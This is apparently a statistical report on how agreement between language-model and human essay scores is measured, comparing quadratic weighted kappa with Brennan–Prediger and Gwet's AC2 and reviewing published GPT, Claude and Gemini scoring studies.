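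Something similar happened in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), in which human examiners and language models scored 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Leaving out one answer at a time gave the examiners alphas from 0.23 to 0.49. Leaving out three answers to one contested question raised their alpha to 0.73, close to the models' 0.79 on the same twelve answers. Dropping the most disputed answers is bound to raise agreement, so 0.73 is not a better estimate, but most of the apparent gap between examiners and models came from that one question. The bootstrap interval for the gap ran from 0.03 to 0.76, and it may still be too narrow, because the bootstrap resampled answers individually even though the disputed ones belonged to the same question.

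Small samples, uneven scores and long scales make each other worse, since a long scale leaves room for an essay to lie far from the rest. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, studied these three conditions using a public essay dataset and synthetic data, and found cases in each where QWK was unstable or misleading. They argue for moving away from QWK and favor versions of Gwet's AC2, a coefficient whose chance correction shrinks as scores bunch together. Every statistic is somewhat unstable in small samples, so the case against QWK depends on whether the alternatives are steadier and can still detect when a model cannot tell essays apart.

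### How many essays are enough

For building a scoring model that gives students feedback, Haberman and Sinharay (2008), in the ETS report *Sample-Size Requirements for Automated Essay Scoring*, concluded that several hundred essays appear to be enough for a single prompt, and that fewer than 100 per prompt may often do when one model covers a family of prompts. A developer with enough essays to fit a model may still have too few left to measure its QWK precisely.

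*The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005), written for physical therapists, covers sample-size requirements along with prevalence, bias and other factors that change kappa. The number of cases a study needs to show that kappa is above a chosen value depends heavily on that value. By the Fisher method, if a machine's true QWK is 0.80, a study needs about 10 essays for an 80% chance of showing that its QWK is above 0, but about 150 for the same chance of showing that it is above 0.70. If the true QWK is 0.75, the study needs about 700 essays to show that it is above 0.70.

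For this reason, a p-value testing whether QWK differs from zero, which statistical software prints by default, is of little use in essay scoring. Better-than-chance agreement with human raters isn't enough to justify adopting a scoring engine. Someone planning a study can instead choose a sample size that gives a confidence interval of the desired width. Near a QWK of 0.70, an interval of about ±0.05 requires 400 essays, and one of ±0.03 requires about 1,100.

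These numbers assume well-behaved scores. According to AgreeStat, the website of Kilem Gwet, the statistician who devised AC2, no number of extra subjects can guarantee a small standard error for coefficients of the kappa family. For any given population of essays, the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. But its size depends on the spread of the scores, which the planner may not know in advance, and if the essays that supply most of the spread are rare enough, any fixed sample can be too small. In the example with one very weak essay in fifty, a test set of 1,000 would contain only about 20 very weak essays, and QWK would depend largely on how the machine scored them. A pilot sample reduces the risk. So does deliberately including more essays from the ends of the scale in the test set, but this changes the spread and therefore the QWK.

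### A QWK near zero on 67 essays

*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with human raters on 67 Italian essays from a master's course in psychology, with a total score out of 30. Each model scored every essay three times, and the team averaged the results. QWK with the human scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, and none of the values differed significantly from zero.

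Such a result could arise because the models ranked the essays badly, because they used the scale differently from the human raters, or because the human scores were too noisy to match. The means and standard deviations settle part of the question, because they fix the factor that multiplies the correlation in QWK's concordance form. That factor is the highest QWK a model could have reached with its scores in a perfect order:

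| | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest possible QWK | Reported QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 26.34 | 2.17 | | |
| Claude 3.5 | 29.14 | 0.57 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 28.98 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 27.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek v2 | 26.79 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 24B | 25.63 | 0.80 | 0.59 | −0.04 |

None of the five models could have come near a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70. The human scores ranged from 19 to 30, but at least half of DeepSeek's averages were exactly 27. A program that gave every essay a 26 would have had a root mean squared error of about 2.2 points, smaller than that of any of the models.

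The models also ranked the essays poorly. Rank correlations between their totals and the human totals ranged from −0.03 to 0.09. With 67 essays, the confidence interval around a correlation of zero is about −0.24 to 0.24, so the sample is large enough to rule out strong agreement on the order but not a weak relationship.

Noise in the human scores is unlikely to be the main reason for the low agreement, because the scores would have had to be almost entirely noise to make a good scorer look poor. Two people scored each essay, but nobody recorded who gave which score, so Gaggioli and colleagues could not calculate human–human agreement. Even if rater error had made up three quarters of the variance in the human scores, though, a machine that knew every true score would still have correlated with them at about 0.5.

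The models' inconsistency is a better explanation. Kendall's W, which measures how similarly several rankings order the same items, is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0.33 when three rankings are unrelated. Across each model's three runs, W for the total score was between 0.13 and 0.42, though tied scores, which these models produced often, can lower W. On the figures given, a model's ranking of the essays in one run was a poor guide to its ranking in the next, and this keeps its scores from agreeing closely with anyone else's.

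The finding covers one course, one set of instructions and models that newer ones have since replaced. The DeepSeek model tested was Prover v2, which was built to write formal mathematical proofs.

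## Whether Gwet's AC2 is a better measure

DeepSeek's scores for the 67 Italian essays had a QWK of 0.02, but they typically differed from the human scores by only about 2.3 points out of 30. If the scale runs from 0 to 30, their Brennan–Prediger coefficient is about 0.97. This is one of two measures that critics propose instead of QWK. The other is Gwet's AC2, which Yannakoudakis and Cummins recommend and Albatarni and Elsayed favor. Both coefficients differ from QWK only in how they estimate chance agreement.

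### Two other estimates of chance

QWK, AC2 and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient all have the form $(P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$. With squared weights, the observed agreement $P_o$ is the quadratic weighted agreement described earlier, which is 0.984 for both the widely spread set of ten essays and the bunched set.

QWK bases the chance agreement $P_e$ on how often each rater gave each score. Brennan and Prediger instead suppose that a guessing rater is equally likely to give any score on the scale. With the report's earlier weights $w_{ij}$ and a scale of $\ell$ points, chance agreement is then the average credit over all possible pairs of scores:

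$$P_e = \frac{1}{\ell^2}\sum_{i,j}(1 - w_{ij})$$

On a 1–6 scale, chance agreement is 0.767 whatever the essays are like, so the coefficient is (0.984 − 0.767)/(1 − 0.767) = 0.93 for both sets.

AC2 multiplies the same average by an estimate of how often raters guess. Xie, Gadepalli and Cheetham, in *A Study of Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients for the Measurement of Multi-Rater Consistency*, write it as

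$$P_e = P(R)\times\frac{1}{\ell^2}\sum_{i,j}(1 - w_{ij}) \qquad\qquad P(R) = \frac{\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)}{1 - 1/\ell}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of all the scores, from both raters, that equal $k$. $P(R)$ is 1 when the raters use every score equally often and 0 when they give every essay the same score. It is 0.85 for the wide-spread essays, which makes $P_e$ 0.65 and AC2 0.95. For the bunched essays it is 0.41, which makes $P_e$ 0.31 and AC2 0.98.

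With squared weights, each coefficient equals 1 minus the MSE divided by a baseline, and the baselines are easier to compare than the formulas:

| | QWK baseline | Brennan–Prediger baseline | AC2 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-spread essays | 1.8 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Bunched essays | 0.4 | 5.8 | 17.2 |

The Brennan–Prediger baseline is always $(\ell^2-1)/6$, so on a given scale the coefficient is a linear rescaling of the MSE. As scores cluster more closely, QWK's baseline shrinks while AC2's grows. AC2 is never lower than the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, because $P(R)$ cannot exceed 1.

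### The case against kappa's idea of chance

Kappa calculates chance agreement as if the two raters' scores were unrelated on every essay. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, instead assumes that agreement is due to chance only when at least one rater guesses, and that raters guess on only some cases. AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter from Gwet's handbook, calls the other cases "textbook" cases, which raters can classify with confidence. Gwet wants a coefficient to estimate how often raters agree on the cases that remain after chance agreements are removed.

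In the chapter, Gwet also defends the assumption that a rater who guesses is equally likely to choose any category. Gwet argues that a rater who thinks one category is more likely than the others should choose it, and that this choice is not a guess.

To illustrate Gwet's objection, suppose two raters sort essays into pass and fail. Each knows the right answer for 80% of the essays and tosses a coin for the rest, so each is right 90% of the time and they agree on 82% of essays. If we remove the chance agreements, they agree on 78% of the remaining essays, which is the value Gwet wants to recover.

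| Share of essays that deserve to fail | Kappa | Brennan–Prediger | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

AC1 is the unweighted version of AC2. All three coefficients are too low when half the essays deserve to fail. When few deserve to fail, AC1 comes close to 0.78 and kappa falls to 0.25, even though the raters are equally skilled in both cases.

Gwet also thinks a correction for chance should not move a coefficient far from the agreement rate. In an example from the chapter, two clinicians sorted 100 patients with back pain into three diagnoses and agreed on 65% of them. Kappa was 0.32 and AC1 was 0.53, and Gwet attributes kappa's low value to an excessive correction. But being close to the agreement rate is by itself a weak reason to prefer a coefficient, since a researcher could just report the agreement rate.

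The most doubtful step is estimating $P(R)$, how often raters guess. Gwet infers it from how evenly the raters use the scale, since random ratings would spread evenly over it. Xie and colleagues object that $P(R)$ therefore measures evenness, not difficulty. In their example, two raters sort 20 subjects into two categories and agree on 18, and each rater uses each category ten times. The formula gives a $P(R)$ of 1, the maximum, as if every subject were hard to rate.

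Essay scores raise the same problem. The machine's errors were the same size in both sets of ten essays, but $P(R)$ is twice as high for the set with widely spread scores. A class with a mix of strong and weak writers is not necessarily harder to score than one whose writers are similar in ability.

Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, defend Gwet's estimate with evidence from coding tasks, in which people sort material into categories. They report that AC1's chance term rises strongly with task difficulty, while the chance term in Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, falls. This supports the estimate where difficulty and evenness go together, but Xie and colleagues' example shows that they don't always.

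Equal odds are also hard to believe for an ordered scale. A rater who is unsure about an essay is usually choosing between neighboring scores, such as 3 and 4, and is less likely to give it a 1 or a 6. Both rival coefficients therefore compare the machine with much wilder guesses than any trained rater would make. Those guesses are even easier to beat if the scale has points that nobody uses. If the ten wide-spread essays had received the same scores on a 1–10 scale, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient would rise from 0.93 to 0.98 and AC2 from 0.95 to 0.99, while QWK would stay at 0.78.

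### The constant-score test

A program that gives every essay the same score offers a simple test of any coefficient, because it knows nothing about the essays. Here are the results for the earlier examples, together with a second uninformative scorer, which shuffles the machine's scores at random among the essays:

| | QWK | Brennan–Prediger | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-spread essays, machine | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
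| Wide-spread essays, every essay a 4 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Wide-spread essays, machine's scores shuffled (average) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Bunched essays, machine | 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Bunched essays, every essay a 4 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

QWK separates the one informative scorer from the rest. The other measures' high values for the essays with bunched scores correctly reflect small errors, but they don't show whether the program can tell better essays from worse ones.

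AC2 can also rank a machine with a larger mean squared error above one with a smaller error, a fault the Brennan–Prediger coefficient does not share. The harsh machine, which scored every wide-spread essay a point too low, had an MSE of 1.0 and an AC2 of 0.86. The program that gives every essay a 4 has a larger MSE, 1.2, but a higher AC2, 0.91. Giving a single score lowers $P(R)$, so the formula counts more of the program's agreement as genuine. A developer tuning a model for AC2 could therefore raise it by making the model use less of the scale, even if its errors grew. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient ranks the two by their MSE, with 0.83 for the harsh machine and 0.79 for the program.

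Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, found the same behavior in ratings with two categories. In their example, two raters each rate 90% of cases positive, so they must agree on at least 80% of cases. If they agree on exactly 80%, they never rate the same case negative, and kappa is −0.11 while AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke trace this to AC1's chance term. With two categories and equal rates of positive ratings, what Gwet calls chance agreement equals the probability that two independent raters disagree, which falls as the ratings become more lopsided. They add that other researchers have also noted high AC2 values for ratings with no association.

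The simulation by Xie and colleagues gives a similar result. They generated random scores for 50 subjects from five raters on a four-point scale, with no reference to the subjects, and gradually concentrated the scores on one value. Kappa stayed near 0, while the Brennan–Prediger coefficient and AC1 rose toward 1. A kappa near 0 is fair here because the scores contained no information about the subjects, but Xie and colleagues present it as the paradox to be fixed.

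The thresholds for QWK don't carry over to the other agreement coefficients. On a 1–6 scale, a Brennan–Prediger coefficient of 0.70 allows a typical error of 1.3 points, and the program that gives a 4 to every essay in the set with widely spread scores would pass. Vach and Gerke also reject the use of the Landis and Koch labels for AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, kappa for diagnoses of personality disorder ranged from 0 to 1.00 and AC1 from 0.752 to 1.000. All of those AC1 values would be at least "substantial" by the Landis and Koch labels.

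### Two questions

The disagreement is more about what a researcher wants to know than about arithmetic. For the bunched essays, the QWK of 0 is misleading about how far the machine's scores are from a human's, and the AC2 of 0.98 is misleading about whether the machine can tell a better essay from a worse one.

An example from Gwet's 2008 paper shows where the two camps disagree. Two raters looked for a trait in 125 people and agreed on 118, all of them positive. One rater found 2 people without the trait and the other found 5, with no overlap. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this counterintuitive and expects the raters to have high reliability; AC1 for the same table is 0.94. Gwet has a point if the purpose is to describe the 125 people, but the raters have shown no ability to find the few without the trait.

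Vach and Gerke cite Vach's 2005 defence of kappa, *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*, for the view that critics have exaggerated kappa's problems, which arise partly because any reasonable measure must depend on both the agreement rate and the prevalence. For example, 80% agreement is impressive when positive and negative ratings are equally common, but it is the lowest possible when both raters give 90% positive ratings.

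They also answer the claim that AC1 has less bias than kappa. Gwet measured bias as the distance from a "true" reliability defined by the same model that produced AC1, so AC1 naturally came closer. The same objection applies to the 0.78 in the pass–fail example above, which is the right target only if one accepts that raters either know the answer or toss a coin.

Feng and Zhao's paper replies to Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, and disagrees with him about what reliability means. Krippendorff defined reliability as the ability to rely on data in studying something, and held that data need enough variation before anyone can judge it. Feng and Zhao want reliability to describe whether coders give consistent results. If two coders give every item the same code, they are perfectly consistent, but we can't tell from their data whether they would have noticed a difference between items.

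Powers (2012) criticizes kappa but does not side with Gwet. *The Problem with Kappa* warns that a system's kappa can roughly halve when the balance of categories reverses between testing and use. But Powers also sets aside coefficients that assume equal odds for every category, arguing that a chance correction has to account for how often each category occurs.

A testing program has to answer both questions, and no single coefficient does.

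### Graduate essays with bunched scores

Wang and colleagues reported adjacent agreement as well as QWK in their study of graduate students' literature reviews, for two reasons. Human and model scores clustered around their means, and the assessors themselves were often inconsistent by a point. One assessor accidentally scored the same essay twice, four days apart, and gave the same score on five of the nine criteria and a score that differed by one point on the other four. Another wrote "Decent number of citations" on three essays and scored them 6, 7 and 8.

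The two statistics ranked the pairs differently. These are some of the results over all nine criteria, with the human assessors labeled B, C and F. The models scored the criteria either in one response or in separate prompts:

| Pair | QWK | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.41 | 74% |
| C and F | 0.30 | 65% |
| B and F | 0.25 | 79% |
| F and GPT-4o, separate prompts | 0.24 | 81% |
| F and Llama 3, separate prompts | 0.18 | 88% |
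| C and Gemini 1.5, one response | 0.08 | 21% |
| B and Llama 3, one response | −0.06 | 63% |

Across all human-model pairs, QWK ranged from −0.06 to 0.24 and adjacent agreement (scores within one point of each other) from 21% to 88%. Among pairs of humans, the one with the highest adjacent agreement had the lowest QWK.

Adjacent agreement shows differences that QWK misses. QWK was close to zero both for Gemini with C and for Llama with B, but Gemini was within a point of C only a third as often as Llama was within a point of B. Gemini's average scores on the nine criteria were between 4.5 and 6.3, while C's were between 7.6 and 8.2, a difference that a student would notice.

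Wang and colleagues conclude, mainly from adjacent agreement, that the models can score approximately like humans. The constant-score test weakens that conclusion. Assessor F's average scores on the criteria ranged from 6.6 to 7.3, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.0. If the scores were roughly normal, a program that gave every essay a 7 on every criterion would have been within a point of F about 90% of the time, slightly more often than Llama 3, at 88%. Llama 3's result is therefore evidence that it scored at about F's level, but not that it could judge the essays.

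The other coefficients would also have hidden the problem. For content and clarity of ideas, where B and F had a QWK of only 0.11, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient would be about 0.88, and AC2 would be even higher.

### Which statistics to report together

People who care most about the size of errors could report the MSE, or exact and adjacent agreement, with a rank correlation to show whether the machine orders the essays correctly. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend such a pair, AC2 and a rank correlation, for choosing language models to grade the results of legal searches on a four-point scale. Their figures show why one statistic is not enough:

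| Model | AC2, squared weights | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Llama 2 ordered the documents better than Mistral did, but its scores were further from the human ones. Rescaling them might fix this. Pradhan and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35 for GPT-4o. Most of the gap between 0.35 and 0.78 probably comes from the weights rather than from how chance agreement is handled, since kappa counted near misses as full disagreements and Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was 0.70.

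Defenders of kappa could accept QWK alongside the agreement rate and the distribution of scores, because Vach and Gerke argue that nobody can interpret an agreement rate without knowing how common each score is. In either pairing, it is easy to add the result for a program that gives all the essays the same score, which shows how much of the agreement is possible without reading them.

A third option avoids chance correction. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends specific agreement, which gives a separate percentage for each category. The percentage is the number of cases that both raters put in the category, divided by the average number that each put there. For Gwet's 125 people, specific agreement is 97% for the positive ratings and 0% for the negative ones, which shows why one coefficient is high and the other is not. For the ten bunched essays, it is 75% for a score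 of 4 and 0% for a 3 or a 5. The method suits short scales best. On a scale of 0 to 30, most scores occur too rarely for a percentage to mean much, so a researcher would first have to group them into bands.

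## What values GPT-family models have reached

Published QWK values for language models range from 0.00 to 0.97, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. The range comes from *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers 65 studies, dated January 2022 to August 2025, that compared a model's essay scores with human ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 appears in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, compared with 5 for Claude and 3 for Gemini.

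Li and colleagues recorded QWK values for 38 of the studies. The lowest value, 0.00, comes from Y. Kim's test of GPT-4 on a local placement exam, and the highest comes from Oketch and colleagues' comparison of closed and open models. Both papers appeared in 2025, so the range does not simply reflect models improving over time.

### Why the survey gives no average

Li and colleagues did not average the values, because the studies did not report comparable numbers. Some used Pearson's or Spearman's correlation, which can be much higher than QWK. Many gave a long list of values, one for each model, prompt or rubric criterion. Others gave only the highest value, or an average. Li and colleagues suspect that computer scientists are more likely than researchers in language and education to publish only their best results.

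Reporting only the best QWK from several attempts overstates agreement. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on 100 essays, and each prompt has a true QWK of 0.60. If the sampling errors were independent, the highest of the ten observed values would average about 0.69. The real inflation is smaller because all ten prompts score the same essays and share much of the error, but it grows with the number of attempts. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) tested 523 prompt configurations across 15 open-weight models on 631 German student responses. Replacing one human rater with the best configuration kept or improved agreement on 91 of 103 scoring criteria, but a configuration chosen in advance would probably do worse.

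Values also vary widely within a single study. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues in which QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompting method and dataset. An average over studies would reduce that range to one number.

The survey's conclusion changed between versions, although it covered the same 65 studies. In the first version, from December 2025, Li and colleagues counted 40 studies with QWK values, ranging from −0.10 to 0.97. They excluded values below 0.10 and above 0.90 and described the rest as typically between 0.30 and 0.80, which they called moderate to good agreement. Excluding the extremes made the results look more consistent than they were.

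The revised version gives the full range and compares it with the 0.70 rule. Many values fall below 0.70, and Li and colleagues now say the evidence does not show enough agreement to support scoring essays with language models, although some models do well under particular conditions. The revision also drops the −0.10, which came from a 2023 test of Bard, Google's first chatbot. It cites the same study for Pearson correlations instead, so the first version had probably mistaken one statistic for another.

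In their revised version, Li and colleagues also became more cautious about what raises agreement. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, prompts with detailed rubrics and example essays did better than bare ones, and studies of public datasets reported higher values than studies of classroom writing. They treat these patterns as impressions because the studies did not consistently vary one condition at a time.

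### From GPT-3 to GPT-4o

Results from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, since OpenAI has replaced the models several times. In one of the earliest, from 2023, Mizumoto and Eguchi had text-davinci-003, a forerunner of ChatGPT, score 12,100 essays from TOEFL11, a public collection of writing by English learners. Human raters had sorted the essays into low, medium and high. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gives the QWK as 0.39 for the model alone and 0.62 when Mizumoto and Eguchi combined its scores with hand-built measures of the language in each essay.

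Also in 2023, Yancey and colleagues tested GPT-4 on short essays by second-language writers, scored on the CEFR, the European scale of language ability. In later papers, Baumartz and colleagues write that GPT-4 performed on a par with conventional scoring systems, while Corsi and colleagues write that it came near human agreement only when the prompt included example essays with their scores, and still fell short of a trained system. These accounts could both be right if the gap between GPT-4 and the trained system was small.

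In 2025, Yoshida returned to TOEFL11 to compare GPT-4o-mini, a small model from the following generation, with small models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. The study used three versions of the rubric. More detailed rubrics gave slightly higher QWK for every model except Google's, but the differences were not significant. QWK reached only about 0.6, and Yoshida judged the method "not yet ready for practical use".

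### Newer models

The newest GPT model with a published QWK on student essays appears to be GPT-5.4, tested by Corsi and colleagues. OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 series, which researchers have barely tested on essays. The nearest evidence is *What a difference two years make* (2026), in which GPT-6 Astra scored a handwritten physics exam directly from the scanned pages. The measure of fit between its scores and the human ones was 0.94, compared with 0.46 for a GPT-4 system in 2024. That is a large improvement, but physics solutions have right and wrong steps, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model judges prose.

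*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) covers GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, but on short answers rather than essays. It compares scores by counting mismatches over ten yes-or-no rubric categories, so its results cannot be listed with QWK values.

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) tested 18 open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0. This collection is newer than the original ASAP and contains argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Each model received the official rubric and one essay at a time, with no examples, and gave a score from 1 to 6. gpt-oss-120b had a QWK of 0.32 and gpt-oss-20b had 0.27. The best of the 18, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, reached 0.60.

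*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, an earlier paper by another team, reports almost the same values for the gpt-oss models on ASAP 2.0 (0.30 and 0.26), so the low results don't come from one team's prompt.

These values are also very low in practical terms. A program that gave every sampled essay a 3 would match the human score 37% of the time and come within a point of it 85% of the time. The larger gpt-oss model matched it 40% of the time and came within a point 86% of the time. The figures for the smaller model were 36% and 82%.

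Corsi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on real psychology coursework and exam answers from three British universities, marked on the usual scale of 0 to 100. They tried 27 prompts on 153 assignments, kept the one with the smallest error and ran it on 608 other assignments. The chosen prompt included short descriptions of the grade boundaries, the usual frequency of each grade and a warning against bunching marks in the middle. It also asked for a judgment on each criterion.

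| Model | Essays | Number | Scale | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | English learners (TOEFL11) | 12,100 | 3 levels | 0.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | US grades 6–10 (ASAP 2.0) | 1,000 | 1–6 | 0.27 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US grades 6–10 (ASAP 2.0) | 1,000 | 1–6 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Psychology, Cambridge | 106 | 0–100, 17 permitted marks | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Psychology, Nottingham | 138 | 0–100, 17 permitted marks | 0.35 |
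| GPT-5.4 | Psychology, Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0–100, 32 permitted marks | 0.28 |

None of these values reaches 0.70. The models in the table received instructions but no training on scored essays.

GPT-5.4's rank also varied by university. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.49) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.48) at Cambridge, but slightly lower than both at the other two universities. Its accuracy depended less on the wording of the prompt than the other models' did. Across the 27 prompts, its typical error ranged from 8.8 to 9.5 marks, while Gemini's ranged from 8.6 to 11.9.

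### Models trained on scored essays

A trained model learns from essays that people have already scored, so it can pick up how often the raters gave each score and what they rewarded. On the same essays, trained models have usually agreed with human raters more closely than prompted models have.

The gap between trained and prompted models is wide on ASAP 2.0. Rangel and Davalos cite earlier work in which models trained on the dataset reached QWK values of 0.78 to 0.80, above the human–human QWK of 0.745. Even word-count cut-offs beat the prompted models. Rangel and Davalos used 100 scored essays to find the word counts that best separated one score from the next, and got a QWK of 0.69 when they applied those cut-offs to the other 900.

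Adding the average score from the three best open-weight models to the word count raised QWK to 0.76, about the same as agreement between human raters. With only 25 scored essays, the combination still reached 0.72. Much of the advantage of trained models therefore comes from learning how a particular group of raters used the scale, which takes far fewer essays than training a scoring system.

Kim, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Machine Learning*, made a similar comparison between ChatGPT and four algorithms based on decision trees, which predicted scores from text statistics such as word count. They used 2,687 essays by children in grades 4 to 7 on whether their schools should use iPads, and the 1,800 essays of ASAP prompt 2, written by tenth graders on censorship in libraries and scored from 1 to 6. The trained algorithms consistently predicted writing quality better than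 ChatGPT, though ChatGPT did well at deciding which side of the argument an essay took.

In Arabic, the gap is about as wide as on ASAP 2.0. In *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?*, Ghazawi and Simpson (2025) tested ChatGPT and other large models on 2,046 answers by undergraduates to 12 questions in four courses, graded from 0 to 5. The best large model was ACEGPT, an Arabic model built on Meta's Llama 2 and not an OpenAI product, with a QWK of 0.67. A much smaller model based on BERT, trained on the course directors' marks, reached 0.88.

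Pooling may explain some of that difference, if marks ran higher in some courses than others and the trained model learned this. Ghazawi and Simpson do not give a human–human QWK to compare with the 0.88, because they treated the course director's mark as the truth.

The advantage comes from training rather than from any particular model family. Baumartz and colleagues cite a study by Latif and Zhai in which GPT-3.5, after training on scored science answers, beat a BERT-based system by 9.1% on average. Good prompting can also narrow the gap. Baumartz and colleagues also cite a study by Huang and Wilson in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could match systems built on text features when the prompts were well structured and included examples, although Huang and Wilson still called the feature-based systems "the most reliable".

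Human–human QWK is an imperfect standard for these models because it can underestimate the highest value a machine could reach, as Uto showed. It also depends on the sample. Uto's average for the eight original ASAP prompts was 0.754, while *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) gives 0.769 for a sample of 1,199 of the essays. For the British coursework, Corsi and colleagues had no second set of marks, so they used published correlations between markers, which range from 0.47 to 0.93.

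### How much depends on the question

The effects of the model and the task are easier to separate in short-answer scoring, because many teams have used the same ten questions. These school science and reading questions come from the short-answer counterpart of ASAP, and their answers average 24 to 59 tokens (roughly words). All 890 QWK values that Hardy analyzed, from eight studies, are for these questions.

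Median QWK varies widely between studies. It was 0.76 in a 2022 study by Ormerod, who trained BERT and related models on scored answers, and 0.63 in a 2024 study by Jiang and Bosch, who prompted GPT-4. It was 0.45 in a study by Sivakumar and colleagues, who prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three other models.

Hardy fitted statistical models that divide this variation among its sources. The table below comes from a version that excludes Sivakumar and colleagues and one other study, both of which contained some implausible results, leaving 490 values. The second column converts Hardy's figures from the Fisher scale into the typical difference each source makes to a QWK of about 0.65.

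| Source of variation | Standard deviation, Fisher scale | Typical difference in QWK | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers trained or prompted the model | 0.21 | 0.12 | 54% |
| Question | 0.10 | 0.06 | 12% |
| Study | 0.08 | 0.05 | 8% |
| Language model | 0.07 | 0.04 | 6% |
| Unexplained | 0.13 | 0.08 | 21% |

The question affects agreement more than the language model does, and the training method affects it more than either. The shares of variance cover only the variation left after Hardy controlled for several known factors, including whether a question tested reading or science. Reading questions lowered agreement by about 0.2 on the Fisher scale, which would reduce a QWK of 0.65 to 0.52. Five of the ten questions test reading, so including this effect roughly doubles the variance due to the question.

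The 54% is the least certain figure because it is based on four training methods, which overlap heavily with the studies. In another version of the analysis, the standard deviation fell to 0.12 for the training method and 0.02 for the language model, rose to 0.17 for the study, and stayed at 0.10 for the question.

Hardy also concludes that GPT-style models, which generate text one word-piece at a time, do worse than models like BERT, which read a whole passage at once. The reported shortfall of 0.37 is a coefficient from the Fisher scale, converted as if it were itself a QWK, so it is not a difference between two QWK values. If a BERT-type model had a QWK of 0.75, this coefficient implies that a GPT-style model would have a QWK of about 0.52, a drop of about 0.23 rather than 0.37.

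It is also unclear whether the shortfall comes from the GPT-style models themselves or from prompting them instead of training them. All the models that researchers only prompted were GPT-style, and almost all the models they fully trained were BERT-style.

A question that is easy for people to score can be hard for models. In one example, students read a story and named one trait of a character called Rose, with a supporting detail. Human raters had a QWK of 0.97 with each other, the highest for any of the ten questions. The best trained model reached 0.73 and GPT-4 reached 0.50. When Hardy tested models on the question, they often gave credit to students who wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping", which describe a feeling and an action rather than a lasting trait. Giving the models more detailed instructions and the full story made little difference.

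Hardy found no relation between human–human QWK and the models' QWK across the ten questions. But with so few questions, the interval around that estimate is wide enough to include a moderate positive or negative relation.

The published values probably overstate the models' performance. Of the 75 studies Hardy found that tested this kind of model on the dataset, 65 reported QWK for only some of the ten questions or not at all. Hardy suspects that many of the researchers left out the questions on which their models did worst.

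### Which differences hold up

Differences in the spread of scores could produce most of the typical range by themselves, because errors of the same size give a lower QWK when the scores bunch together. GPT-5.4's results at the three universities include one gap that comes mostly from the spread and one that does not. The intervals in the table use the Fisher method, and the typical error is the root mean squared error:

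| University | QWK | 95% interval | Standard deviation of human marks | GPT-5.4's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.61 | 0.47–0.72 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Nottingham | 0.35 | 0.19–0.48 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.28 | 0.18–0.37 | 11.2 | 10.9 |

GPT-5.4 was almost as accurate at Nottingham as at Cambridge, but the marks at Nottingham were closer together. By the variance identity, if its errors at Nottingham had been as small as at Cambridge, its QWK there would have been 0.40 instead of 0.35. Most of the gap in QWK between the two universities is therefore due to the narrower spread of marks at Nottingham.

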